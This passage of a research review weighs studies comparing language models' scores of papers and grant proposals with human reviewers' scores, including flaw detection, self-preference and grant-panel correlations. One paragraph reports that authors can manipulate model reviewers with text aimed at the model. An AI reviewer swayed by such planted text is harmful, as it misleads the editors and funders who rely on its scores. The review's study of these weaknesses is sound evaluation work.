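After his retraction test, Thelwall gave the same three models the harder task of identifying mistakes. He gave them the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods. Gemma 3 27B reported errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, so its answers can't help to rank them. GPT-OSS 120B reported them in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. When Thelwall checked a sample of 30 articles, some of the claims were wrong and others concerned trivial slips,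 such as a missing decimal point. He found only two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure about.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes the most direct experiment. The researchers took 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology and had GPT-4o mini make 391 versions with flawed reasoning. In some, a conclusion went beyond the results. In others, the results no longer supported the conclusion, for example because a score in a table was now 0.807 instead of 0.907. For comparison, another model made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as different spelling or layout.

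Twelve reviewing systems then assessed the originals and the altered versions. A system that detected the flaws should have given the flawed versions lower scores, more negative comments and more criticism of their soundness. None of the twelve showed a statistically significant difference between flawed and harmless versions on any of these measures. The largest average difference for any system was 0.13 of the standard deviation that harmless changes produced, compared with 1.70 for a simulated reviewer that detected every flaw.

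However, many of the flaws were subtle. One edit changed a paper's claim to outperform certain earlier methods into a claim to outperform "all existing models", which a busy human reviewer might also miss. Three researchers judged that about 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about which ones. Dycke and Gurevych did not give the flawed papers to human reviewers, so their result doesn't show that people would have done better.

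The systems also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The stronger models of 2026 may well check more. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5's critical comments were a fairly good guide to papers' quality, so they were probably less indiscriminate than Gemma's. Repeating the experiment with such a model would show whether it detects broken reasoning or only responds to better cues.

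### Do models favour machine-written papers?

If models respond to style, they might favour their own. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 human-written ICLR submissions and machine-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek models wrote the machine-written papers and predicted the results of the experiments instead of running them. A reviewing system based on DeepSeek-R1 scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of comparisons and the human-written paper higher in 26%.

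Human readers did not share this preference, although they couldn't tell the two kinds of paper apart by their layout. The same reviewing system's scores had earlier correlated at 0.50 (Pearson's r) with human scores on 100 real submissions, half accepted and half rejected. That is a good result for this field, yet the system preferred papers with made-up results. A correlation measured on human-written papers may therefore not hold once many authors use models to write.

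Li and colleagues attribute the preference partly to language, since the machine-written papers were more concise and used more varied and complex wording. They also found that, even after several revisions, the system gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed matters such as risk and fairness, though human readers considered those papers valuable. DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed papers in the main experiment, so part of the preference may be for text from the same model family.

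General leniency is a different problem. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), fully machine-written reviews gave papers higher scores than human reviews did at nearly every level of quality, and their scores hardly rose as quality improved. Leniency towards all papers can't explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, though, because the same system scored both kinds of paper there.

### Human reviewers use shortcuts too

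Human reviewers are often short of time, and they respond to some of the same cues as the models. *Prestige over merit* calls institutional prestige the best-documented source of unfair advantage in human peer review. Hiding authors' names only partly helps, because reviewers often recognise senior researchers' work anyway. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), which found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. The six models may be fairer than people to writers whose English seems non-native.

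Any shortcut that experts and models share raises the correlation between their scores. A shared shortcut is therefore a reason to trust the expert scores less, as well as a defence of the models.

Human reviewers take different shortcuts, so adding a second reviewer cancels some of their effect. But a model applies much the same preferences to every document, and averaging its repeated scores or adding similar models does little to remove them. If a model is widely used, even a mild preference could affect a whole field rather than the few papers one reviewer scores.

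Authors can also adapt to a model more easily than to an unknown reviewer, since they can test drafts on it as often as they like. Experiments in *Beyond Imitation* confirm that people can manipulate scores with text aimed at the model. Even honest authors may come to use whatever wording scores well. *Review Arcade* invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Nearly all the correlations in this field come from documents whose authors did not expect a model to score them, so the correlations may overstate how well the scores would match experts' once authors expect it.

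## How well do the scores match reviewers on grant and research proposals?

Researchers have tested language models on far fewer grant proposals than articles or conference papers, because funders usually keep unsuccessful applications and reviewers' scores confidential. Only two studies have compared models' scores for research grants with the original reviewers' scores in any detail, and both found fairly weak correlations. Reported agreement is higher for some other kinds of proposal, partly because researchers measured it differently.

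### Research grants in Sweden and the UK

In the first study, Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 round, which were available because Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. Expert panels had scored each application from 0 to 4 on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence. The researchers scanned the printed forms, corrected the text by hand and used Gemma 3 27B to translate the Swedish ones into English. Six open-weight models then scored every application five times. The prompt mentioned the year 1994 repeatedly so that the models would not mark proposals down for being out of date.

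Thelwall and colleagues list the rank correlations between each model's average scores and the panels' average scores:

| Model | Title and summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.21 | too few valid scores |

The mean of these 11 figures is 0.22. As with journal articles, no model did better with the full text than with the title and summary. But with only 142 applications, the 95% confidence interval around Gemma's 0.33 runs from about 0.17 to 0.47, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The models agreed more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the panels.

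Two panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. According to the paper's abstract, Gemma's best result, 0.33, is 56% of that, but it is actually 53%. In the conclusion, the 56% refers instead to the average of all the models' scores from both kinds of input, which would be correct if this average correlated with the panels' scores at about 0.35. The mean result of 0.22 is only 35% of the correlation between the panels. All these percentages are very rough, because the confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.81. Gemma may have agreed with the panels as well as they agreed with each other, or less than half as well.

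Wennerås and Wold studied the same competition in 1997 and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from the panels. Sandström and Thelwall removed the applicants' personal details, which gave the models little basis for the same bias, and any bias found only in the panels' scores would lower the correlation. Removing these details also left the models with little evidence of an applicant's competence, one of the three things they had to score.

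The UK study is much larger and more recent. Its 2,267 applications come from four open calls in 2023, two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). UK Research and Innovation, which oversees both councils, allowed access to the applications only on a secure computer system without an internet connection. Thelwall and colleagues therefore had to use open-weight models of moderate size.

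The models received only two sections of each application, one on the project's vision and one on its approach. The prompts still asked the models to consider the team, the ethics and the costs, because the reviewers had done so, but most of that information was in the missing sections. Thelwall and colleagues expect that the correlations would have been higher with the complete applications.

Gemma 3 27B again did best. The average of ten of its scores, from a short and a long system prompt each used with five wordings of the request, had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. This corresponds to putting 57% to 61% of pairs in the same order as the reviewers, the range mentioned earlier. With five scores averaged, the correlation was 0.24, the same as for the full texts of the Swedish applications. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, did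 consistently worse than Gemma, although they ran slowly and only five scores from each were averaged.

### Why 0.26 is worse than 0.24

As noted earlier, Gemma's 0.26 is a correlation with the average of several reviewers, so it is not comparable with the 0.24 between two single reviewers. If a judge's scores correlate at c with one reviewer's, and any two reviewers' scores correlate at r, then the judge's correlation with the average of k reviewers is

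c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

Gemma's correlation with single reviewers was 0.186. With r = 0.242 and three reviewers, the formula gives 0.26, which is what Thelwall and colleagues found. A human reviewer, whose c is 0.242, would reach 0.34 against the average of three others. The fair comparisons are therefore 0.19 with 0.24, or 0.26 with 0.34. In both cases Gemma's correlation is about three quarters of a reviewer's. (The number of reviewers varied, usually from two to six, so 0.34 is approximate.)

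The table shows Gemma's average correlation with one reviewer or panel member in each call, next to the average correlation between two of them.

| Call | Applications | Gemma and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and a panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.512 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.198 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.488 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
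| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.124 | 0.301 |

Gemma's correlations with reviewers were slightly higher for EPSRC's engineering and physical science applications than for ESRC's social science ones, but EPSRC's reviewers also agreed with one another more. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reviewers' agreement corrects for their random disagreement and gives values between 0.36 and 0.40 in all four calls. These results are not evidence that Gemma scores one council's applications better than the other's.

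### The funding panels

After the reviewers have scored the applications, members of a panel give each shortlisted one a preliminary score from 0 to 10. Gemma did much worse at matching these scores. Its mean rank correlation was 0.17 with the panel's average score and 0.14 with single panellists, compared with 0.38 between two panellists.

That comparison is unfair to Gemma, because panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before they give their own. Two panellists who copied the reviewers' average would agree perfectly, even if that average were a poor guide to the application's quality. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may also agree because they score many applications and so use the scale more consistently than occasional reviewers do. The data can't show how much each reason contributes.

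Panels also score only applications that the reviewers liked, which narrows the range of quality and makes the applications harder for both Gemma and the panellists to rank. The results for single panellists are also noisy. In the first ESRC call, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.003 with one set of panellists' scores, 0.020 with another and 0.206 with a third.

After discussion, the panel agrees on a final score for each application and ranks them. Thelwall and colleagues could not obtain these final scores, so their study doesn't show how many of the successful projects Gemma would also have ranked near the top.

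### Higher correlations for neutron beam time

Scientists also write proposals for time on expensive instruments. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces beams of neutrons for studying materials, and receives more than 500 proposals in a typical half-yearly round. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the two-page proposals for three of the facility's instruments over 20 rounds. At most three experts had scored each proposal.

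Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals for the same instrument in the same round. It summarised both, explained which was better and then named a winner or declared a tie. A Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking, whose rank correlations with the human ranking ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, centred on 0.6. Chance could account for most of this spread, since with 40 proposals in a round, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. The spread therefore doesn't show that the method works in some rounds and fails in others.

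However, Ding and colleagues used Gemini's ranking to break ties in the reviewers' scores, and the reviewers' scores to break ties in Gemini's ranking, which raises the correlations. If the reviewers had given every proposal the same score, the human ranking would have been a copy of Gemini's, and rho would have been 1.

The size of the effect depends on how many proposals share each score. Suppose the reviewers' scores put 40 proposals into four tied groups of ten, and a model ranks all 40 at random. Rho should be about 0, but because the human ranking follows the model's within each group, rho averages (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or 0.23. If the proposals tied only in pairs, the average would be (2 − 1)/(40 − 1), or 0.03. Ding and colleagues say only that some proposals tied, so the effect could be trivial or substantial.

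They also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 in every round when the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings disagree most are left out. Leaving out the largest disagreements is bound to raise the correlation, so this isn't evidence of accuracy. Even for two random rankings of a large number of proposals, it would raise the correlation from 0 to about 0.23. A list of the largest disagreements could still be useful to a committee that wants to check them, which is one of the uses that Ding and colleagues suggest.

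Even so, only a great many ties would reduce a typical correlation from 0.6 to the 0.26 of the UK study. The reason for the better result is harder to identify, because Ding and colleagues used a different model, a different kind of document and pairwise comparison instead of scores. They did not also have Gemini score the proposals one at a time, so we can't tell from the study whether pairwise comparison helped.

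### Did the better proposals lead to more publications?

Ding and colleagues also tested both rankings against something other than opinion, the number of publications that came from each accepted proposal. Their measure is

M = Σ(1 − Rᵢ)pᵢ / Σpᵢ.

Rᵢ is proposal i's position in the ranking, from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom), and pᵢ is its number of publications, with credit divided when a paper drew on several proposals. M is 1 if all the publications came from the top proposal and 0 if they all came from the bottom one. If the ranking were unrelated to publications, M would average 0.5.

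| Instrument | Gemini's ranking | Reviewers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Small-angle scattering (EQ-SANS) | 0.481 | 0.474 |
| Powder diffraction (POWGEN) | 0.542 | 0.514 |

As Ding and colleagues conclude, Gemini was no worse than the reviewers at finding proposals with the potential for publication. But neither ranking was much use for this, since all four figures are close to 0.5.

The test was also hard because it included only proposals that the reviewers had accepted. Rejected proposals got no beam time, so they could not lead to publications. Both rankings might have been able to separate the accepted proposals from the rejected ones. Publication counts are also an imperfect measure of a proposal's quality, since a good experiment can fail for unforeseeable reasons.

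### Applications from nonprofit organisations

Another fairly high correlation comes from a study of applications to a foundation that funds nonprofit projects. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) divided the foundation's marking scheme into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities. A Qwen model made each check using only the relevant parts of the application, and a program combined the results into scores.

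The system's scores for 35 applications had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those of individual reviewers from the original competition, who had finished reviewing before the system existed. This is about twice Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers in the UK study. But the sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.60. The system also had the applications' budgets and supporting documents, which the models in the UK study did not. Like most models, it scored too high, by 0.57 of a point on a five-point scale.

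The foundation's reviewers later reassessed the same applications with access to the system's draft assessments, and the correlation rose to 0.61. The increase is not good evidence of accuracy, because people who have just read a suggested score tend to give a similar one.

The increase also varied by criterion. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.66 on whether a project focused on results, but fell from 0.46 to 0.42 on whether its logic was consistent. If the reviewers had simply copied the drafts, the correlation would probably have risen on every criterion. The scores in the second round may also have been more careful, so the drafts may not explain all of the increase.

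Varapaev and colleagues used the second round to compare their system with a simpler one that judged each criterion with a single prompt. The simpler system reached a correlation of 0.27. This comparison favours their system, because the reviewers had seen its scores but not the simpler system's. A fair test would compare both systems with the original reviews.

The reviewers' second-round comments give some idea of how often the drafts were right. Varapaev and colleagues extracted 1,584 claims from the drafts and had a language model compare them with the comments. The reviewers confirmed 51% of the claims, disputed 19% and did not address the rest. The disputed claims included wrong calculations from the budget and conclusions that relied on documents the system had not seen.

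### Do models notice a proposal's weaknesses?

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether models find the problems that would worry a reviewer, which a correlation does not show. They took six recent EPSRC applications from one university's computer science school and made 42 kinds of change that should weaken a proposal. These included inflating the budget, removing an important member of the team, making the timetable unrealistic, leaving abbreviations unexplained and replacing a project partner with an irrelevant one.

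GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small open-weight model, reviewed the damaged applications in three ways. It read the whole application at once, reviewed it in groups of related sections, or played five reviewers with different priorities, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods. In the third method, a "chair" then combined the five reviews. Three other models judged whether each review had criticised the planted weakness. Overall, GPT-OSS 20B caught 21% of the weaknesses.

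| Method | Weaknesses caught | Reliability of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole application at once | 17% | 0.14 |
| Section by section | 29% | 0.50 |
| Five reviewers and a chair | 17% | 0.11 |

Partial detections count as half in this table. The last column is the intraclass correlation between repeated scores of the same version of an application. With the whole application in one prompt, only about 14% of the variation in scores came from differences between versions, and most of the rest was random. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging ten such scores would raise the reliability to 0.62. When the model reviewed each section separately, a single score had a reliability of 0.50, and averaging five would raise it to 0.83.

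Reviewing by section was therefore more sensitive and more consistent, while using five invented reviewers took far more computing with no added benefit. Six applications are too few to measure a correlation, so this doesn't prove that section-by-section scores match experts' scores better.

The model was best at detecting a mismatch between an application and the funding call, with an average detection score of 41%. It almost never detected a loss of clarity (6%), and it missed every case in which Thorne and colleagues had removed the explanation of an abbreviation. A model can usually interpret an unexplained abbreviation that would confuse a person. But four experienced EPSRC reviewers who read parts of the original applications complained several times about unexplained abbreviations. Models may therefore give unclear proposals higher scores than people do.

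Reviewers also judged the model's comments and accepted most of them as valid, but the comments often concerned compliance, such as with data protection law. The people who reviewed the same applications usually wrote only that the ethical arrangements were adequate, and they focused more on whether the project deserved public money.

Some of the planted weaknesses were subtle, and no human reviewers looked for them, so it is unclear how far 21% is below what people would achieve. The model most easily detected changes that Thorne and colleagues had made to the funding call instead of the application. They suspect that odd requirements stood out because the model had learned what such calls normally contain. Larger and newer models would probably catch more weaknesses.

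### Do models prefer proposals written by AI?

The UK and Swedish applications date from 2023 and 1994, so language models can have written few, if any, of them. Many applicants now use these models, and a study of short physics proposals suggests this could change how well the models' scores match reviewers' scores. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had experts supply the title, background and goal of eight projects. For each project, one researcher and three AI models, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, each wrote a one-page plan. Four senior physicists and two newer models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

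| Plan written by | Physicists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

On average, the physicists rated the researchers' plans about the same as the AI-written ones, while both models rated the AI-written plans nearly a point higher than the researchers'. Claude gave its highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the physicists liked least, so the difference was not just a bias towards plans from the models' own companies.

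Both models also correctly identified every plan as human- or AI-written, while the physicists were right 72% of the time for human-written plans and 79% for AI-written ones. Knowing this could have influenced the models' scores, but the gap was just as large when another OpenAI model scored all the plans before judging who had written them.

The gap was widest for clarity and resource planning, and narrowest for whether the methods suited the goal. The AI-written plans typically had five tidy phases, long lists of tools and a step for managing risks. A model scoring against a list of criteria may give a plan a higher score for mentioning everything on the list, whereas the physicists sometimes found the same features unrealistic or irrelevant.

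A preference of this size would noticeably lower the correlation with experts in a set that mixes AI-written and human-written proposals. Suppose AI wrote half of the proposals, experts rate the two halves equally on average, and a model scores the AI-written half 0.9 points higher. If, within each half, the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.30 with the experts' scores, the correlation for the whole set falls to 0.22.

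The physicists who scored the plans preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects, while the models preferred the AI-written plans in all eight. The study is small, and full applications might give a different result. The physicists are also among the paper's authors, and their ratings often differed. The comparison depends on how much effort eight people put into a one-page plan, and the physicists gave one researcher's plan only 2.4.

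### Choosing between ideas for safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most recent test, examines judgement of the research ideas themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals for research on AI safety, in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four to each question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

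At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, when a researcher felt strongly confident about a judgement, researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. In each of the final test's 92 pairs, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

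The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair, so the team took a score for each proposal from researchers other than the first researcher and their discussion partner, and checked which was higher. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

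Even 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would get about 60% right on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Baig and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy also rose, from 46% to 58%, when it scored the proposals one at a time. But these tests used the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent confirmation.

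Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models of the time on more general tests.

These results look worse than Gemma's on the UK grant applications. Gemma agreed with the reviewers on 57% to 61% of pairs, even though many of those applications were close in quality. This test includes only pairs that a researcher considered clearly different. However, the two sets of human judgments are not equally reliable, because the UK scores are averages of several reviewers and this test uses a single researcher's opinion.

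The models did poorly partly because, when two proposals answered the same question, they tended to choose the one that answered it more directly. The instructions told both the models and the researchers not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but it averaged 60% overall, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues left the question out, the models' accuracy on these same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

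Some models' stated probability that one proposal was better also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two was swapped. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes a constant preference for the first or second proposal, but models that were more sensitive to the order still tended to do worse.

The researchers may not have done their best work either, because they had little time. In a comment on *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources for a considered opinion. The published schedule supports the estimate, as it gave the researchers 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. More time might improve the models' judgements as well as the researchers',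 so it would not necessarily close the gap.

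## Why are the grant results weaker than most?

Comparing one model's results across document types best shows how much weaker the grant results are. Gemma 3 27B's scores for UK grant applications had a correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer's scores. For journal articles in the health and life sciences, its scores had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.38 with those of Thelwall, also a single reader. For impact case studies the correlation was 0.37, although the reference there was a departmental average. Better models in other studies therefore can't explain the whole gap. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Thelwall is not a specialist and scored every article himself, while many specialists reviewed the applications.

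Researchers have suggested several reasons for the gap, and existing data can test most of them, at least roughly.

### How much grant reviewers disagree

Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the ESRC between 2013 and 2018. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2. Applicants could nominate some of their own reviewers, and 59% of these nominees gave the top grade, compared with 17% of independent reviewers. The nominees' scores barely correlated with the independent reviewers' scores (0.07). But without the nominees, the correlation between reviewers was still about 0.2.

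Other funders have similar results. The first four rows of this table come from a list in *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021). The last row gives rank correlations and the others give intraclass correlations for a single reviewer.

| Funder or review body | Applications | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
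| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 260 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 |
| ESRC, 2013 to 2018 | 4,144 | 0.17 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| ESRC and EPSRC, 2023 | 2,267 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

Sandström and Thelwall give the usual range as 0.2 to 0.4, which looks slightly generous, since most of these figures are below 0.3.

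In a well-known study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated the agreement between reviewers at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that an application's fate depended more on the reviewer than on the research. Erosheva and colleagues point out that the study used only 25 applications and that the NIH had funded all of them, which puts them in roughly the top 18%.

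When all the applications are good, they differ less in quality, so reviewers' scores agree less. Erosheva and colleagues found that the reliability of NIH scores was above 0.6 across the full range of applications. If that is the reliability of three reviewers' average score, the reliability of one reviewer's score would be about 0.33. Among the top 18% of applications, it would fall to between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on how accurately the NIH had chosen them. The lower part of that range is compatible with what Pier and colleagues found, so their result doesn't show that NIH reviewers disagree completely about applications in general.

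*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015), by contrast, reports high agreement on applications to an EU programme that funds researchers' training and mobility. But reviewers can give applications similar scores and still rank them differently. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' scores differed least, on average, at the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, yet its reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18. Its scores varied less than the other funders', so even small disagreements could change the ranking. The same may be true of the EU programme, which is highly competitive and attracts strong applications.

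### What disagreement explains

In the UK study, Gemma's average correlation with one reviewer was 0.186, and the average correlation between two reviewers was 0.242. If the disagreement is random, Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' shared opinion (the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give) is

0.186 / √0.242 = 0.38.

A single reviewer's correlation with the same shared opinion is √0.242, or 0.49. Gemma would rank about 62% of pairs of applications in the same order as the shared opinion, and a single reviewer would do so for about 66%.

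Disagreement therefore halves Gemma's correlation, from 0.38 to 0.19. But it also halves a human reviewer's correlation, so it can't explain why Gemma does worse than a reviewer. Gemma's correlation is 77% of a reviewer's both before and after the correction.

Disagreement among reviewers also explains little of the gap between grants and other documents. In the pooled studies of journal peer review, reviewers agreed at 0.34. If the grant reviewers had agreed that well, Gemma's correlation with the average of three of them would have been 0.29 instead of 0.26. Reviewers of ICLR 2027 papers agreed even less than grant reviewers, at about 0.15, yet the three models that Guo tested had correlations of 0.31 to 0.44 with the average of two reviewers. Gemma's correlation with the average of two grant reviewers is 0.24.

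The correction could be misleading if the disagreement is not random. Hesselberg and colleagues found that individual reviewers' stable tendencies, such as being harsh, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer responded to it. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they notice more issues on which informed people differ. If experts have good reasons to disagree, neither a model nor a human reviewer can match them all.

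The weak Swedish results are harder to explain by disagreement, because agreement between the panels there was 0.62. Individual Swedish reviewers may have been no more consistent than usual. If each panel's score were the average of five people's, an agreement of 0.62 between panels would correspond to only 0.25 between individuals. But the models were compared with the panels' scores, which contained much less noise than a single reviewer's, and Gemma's best correlation was still only 0.33.

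Gemma seems to have done about as well in Sweden as in the UK. If its correlation with the experts' shared opinion were 0.38 in both countries, its correlation with the Swedish panels would be 0.38 × √0.62, or 0.30. The observed correlations were 0.33 from summaries and 0.24 from full texts. The human standard differed, because a Swedish panel was apparently a much better judge than a single UK reviewer.

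This conclusion is tentative because the 0.62 comes from only 26 applications. Sandström and Thelwall think that these proposals may have gone to two panels because they were interdisciplinary, so they may not be typical either. The table shows how the conclusion would change if the true level of agreement were at either end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Agreement between panels | Gemma with the shared opinion | One panel with the shared opinion |
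|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

At the lower end, there is no deficit to explain.

### What the models could not see

The UK reviewers judged whole applications, while Gemma had only the sections on vision and approach. The reviewers probably also knew who was applying. Jerrim and de Vries note that the ESRC gave reviewers the applicants' names in the earlier rounds they studied.

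It is possible to calculate how important the missing information would have to be. Suppose the reviewers' shared opinion has one part that depends on the vision and approach, and another, unrelated part that depends on everything else. If the first part accounts for a share v of the variation, a model's correlation with the whole opinion is √v times its correlation with that part. Gemma would then judge what it could see as well as a reviewer judges a whole application if

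v = (0.186 / 0.242)² = 0.59.

The missing information would therefore have to account for about 41% of the variation, which may be too much. Strong teams often write strong plans, so these two sections probably reflect much of what a reviewer learns from the others.

For the Swedish fellowships, the same calculation with Gemma's best result gives (0.33 / 0.62)², or 0.28, so the missing information would have to account for 72% of the variation. The applicant's competence was only one of three criteria, but the applicant could also have affected the scores for the other two. The highest score for methods, for example, required original or hard-to-obtain material, or a technically original method that the applicant had developed. Sandström and Thelwall add that the panels seem to have considered the host institution, and that in a community as small as Swedish medicine they may have known a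 lot about the candidates. The two panels agreed with each other more than with Gemma, as would be expected if they shared knowledge that it lacked.

There is also some evidence against this explanation. The Swedish models did no better with a full proposal than with its summary. If extra pages about the research didn't help, a CV or a budget might not have helped either. However, those documents contain a different kind of information, and nobody has tested whether adding them helps.

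Evidence from astronomy suggests that knowing who the applicants are doesn't always make reviewers agree more. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, studied more than 160,000 reviews of proposals to use ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. Reviewers could see who was applying until 2018, and most have not been able to since 2021. Under both systems, two reviewers working independently put a pair of proposals in the same order 56% to 57% of the time. The most experienced applicants' rankings fell once the observatory began to obscure applicants' names, so the names did affect the scores, but they apparently didn't make reviewers noticeably more consistent. The observatory changed other parts of the process at the same time, which could have hidden an effect. A telescope proposal also depends less on the applicant than a fellowship application does.

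### Why the panel results are even lower

Gemma's correlation with the UK panels' average scores was 0.17. Unlike the reviewers, the panellists scored only shortlisted applications, and this range restriction could explain the whole drop from 0.26.

Suppose the councils shortlisted the 40% of applications with the highest average scores from reviewers, and the panellists reproduced those averages. Gemma's correlation with the averages would fall from 0.26 to about 0.15, even though its scores hadn't changed. If the councils shortlisted 70%, the correlation would fall to 0.19. The true share is unknown, but Jerrim and de Vries report that the ESRC used to reject most proposals that averaged below 4.5. In the 2023 calls, a cut-off of 4.5 would have left roughly a third to two fifths of the applications.

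Gemma's average correlation with single panellists was higher in calls where the panellists' scores varied more. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.46 and 0.75 in the two ESRC calls, and 1.04 and 1.07 in the two EPSRC calls. The correlations, in the same order, were 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.19. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that the wider spread made correlations easier to detect. Four calls are too few to prove this, and the councils differ in other ways.

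Range restriction should have reduced agreement between panellists too, yet their agreement was 0.38, higher than the reviewers'. This is probably because the panellists had all read the same reviews and seen the same scores, so their judgments were not independent. ALMA panels dropped roughly the weakest 30% of proposals before discussing the rest, which should have made agreement harder. Yet the share of proposal pairs that two panellists put in the same order rose from 56–57% to 63–71%, equivalent to a rise in correlation from about 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that social influence, such as deference to a senior colleague, can cause such a rise without making the scores more accurate.

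It is less clear whether range restriction affects the main UK result of 0.26. The reviewers scored all the applications, not just a shortlist, but the applications may already have been quite similar in quality. In the earlier ESRC data, 55% of reviews gave one of the top two grades, and only about a fifth gave one of the bottom three.

Good applications may also be harder to rank than weak ones, although the evidence is thin. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the best ones. Much of this gap could be due to chance. If a quarter of all scores were high enough for funding, a second reviewer whose scores were unrelated to the first's would agree with 75% of rejections but only 25% of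 acceptances. The reviewers' scores, however, were closer together, in points, for the best applications.

### Were the models too weak?

Neither national study tested the strongest models. The UK study could use only open-weight models of moderate size because of confidentiality, and Sandström and Thelwall chose similar models that a funder could run itself.

Model size made some difference in the UK study. The smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, Gemma 3 27B, but the two reasoning models also did worse than Gemma 3 27B, despite being slightly larger.

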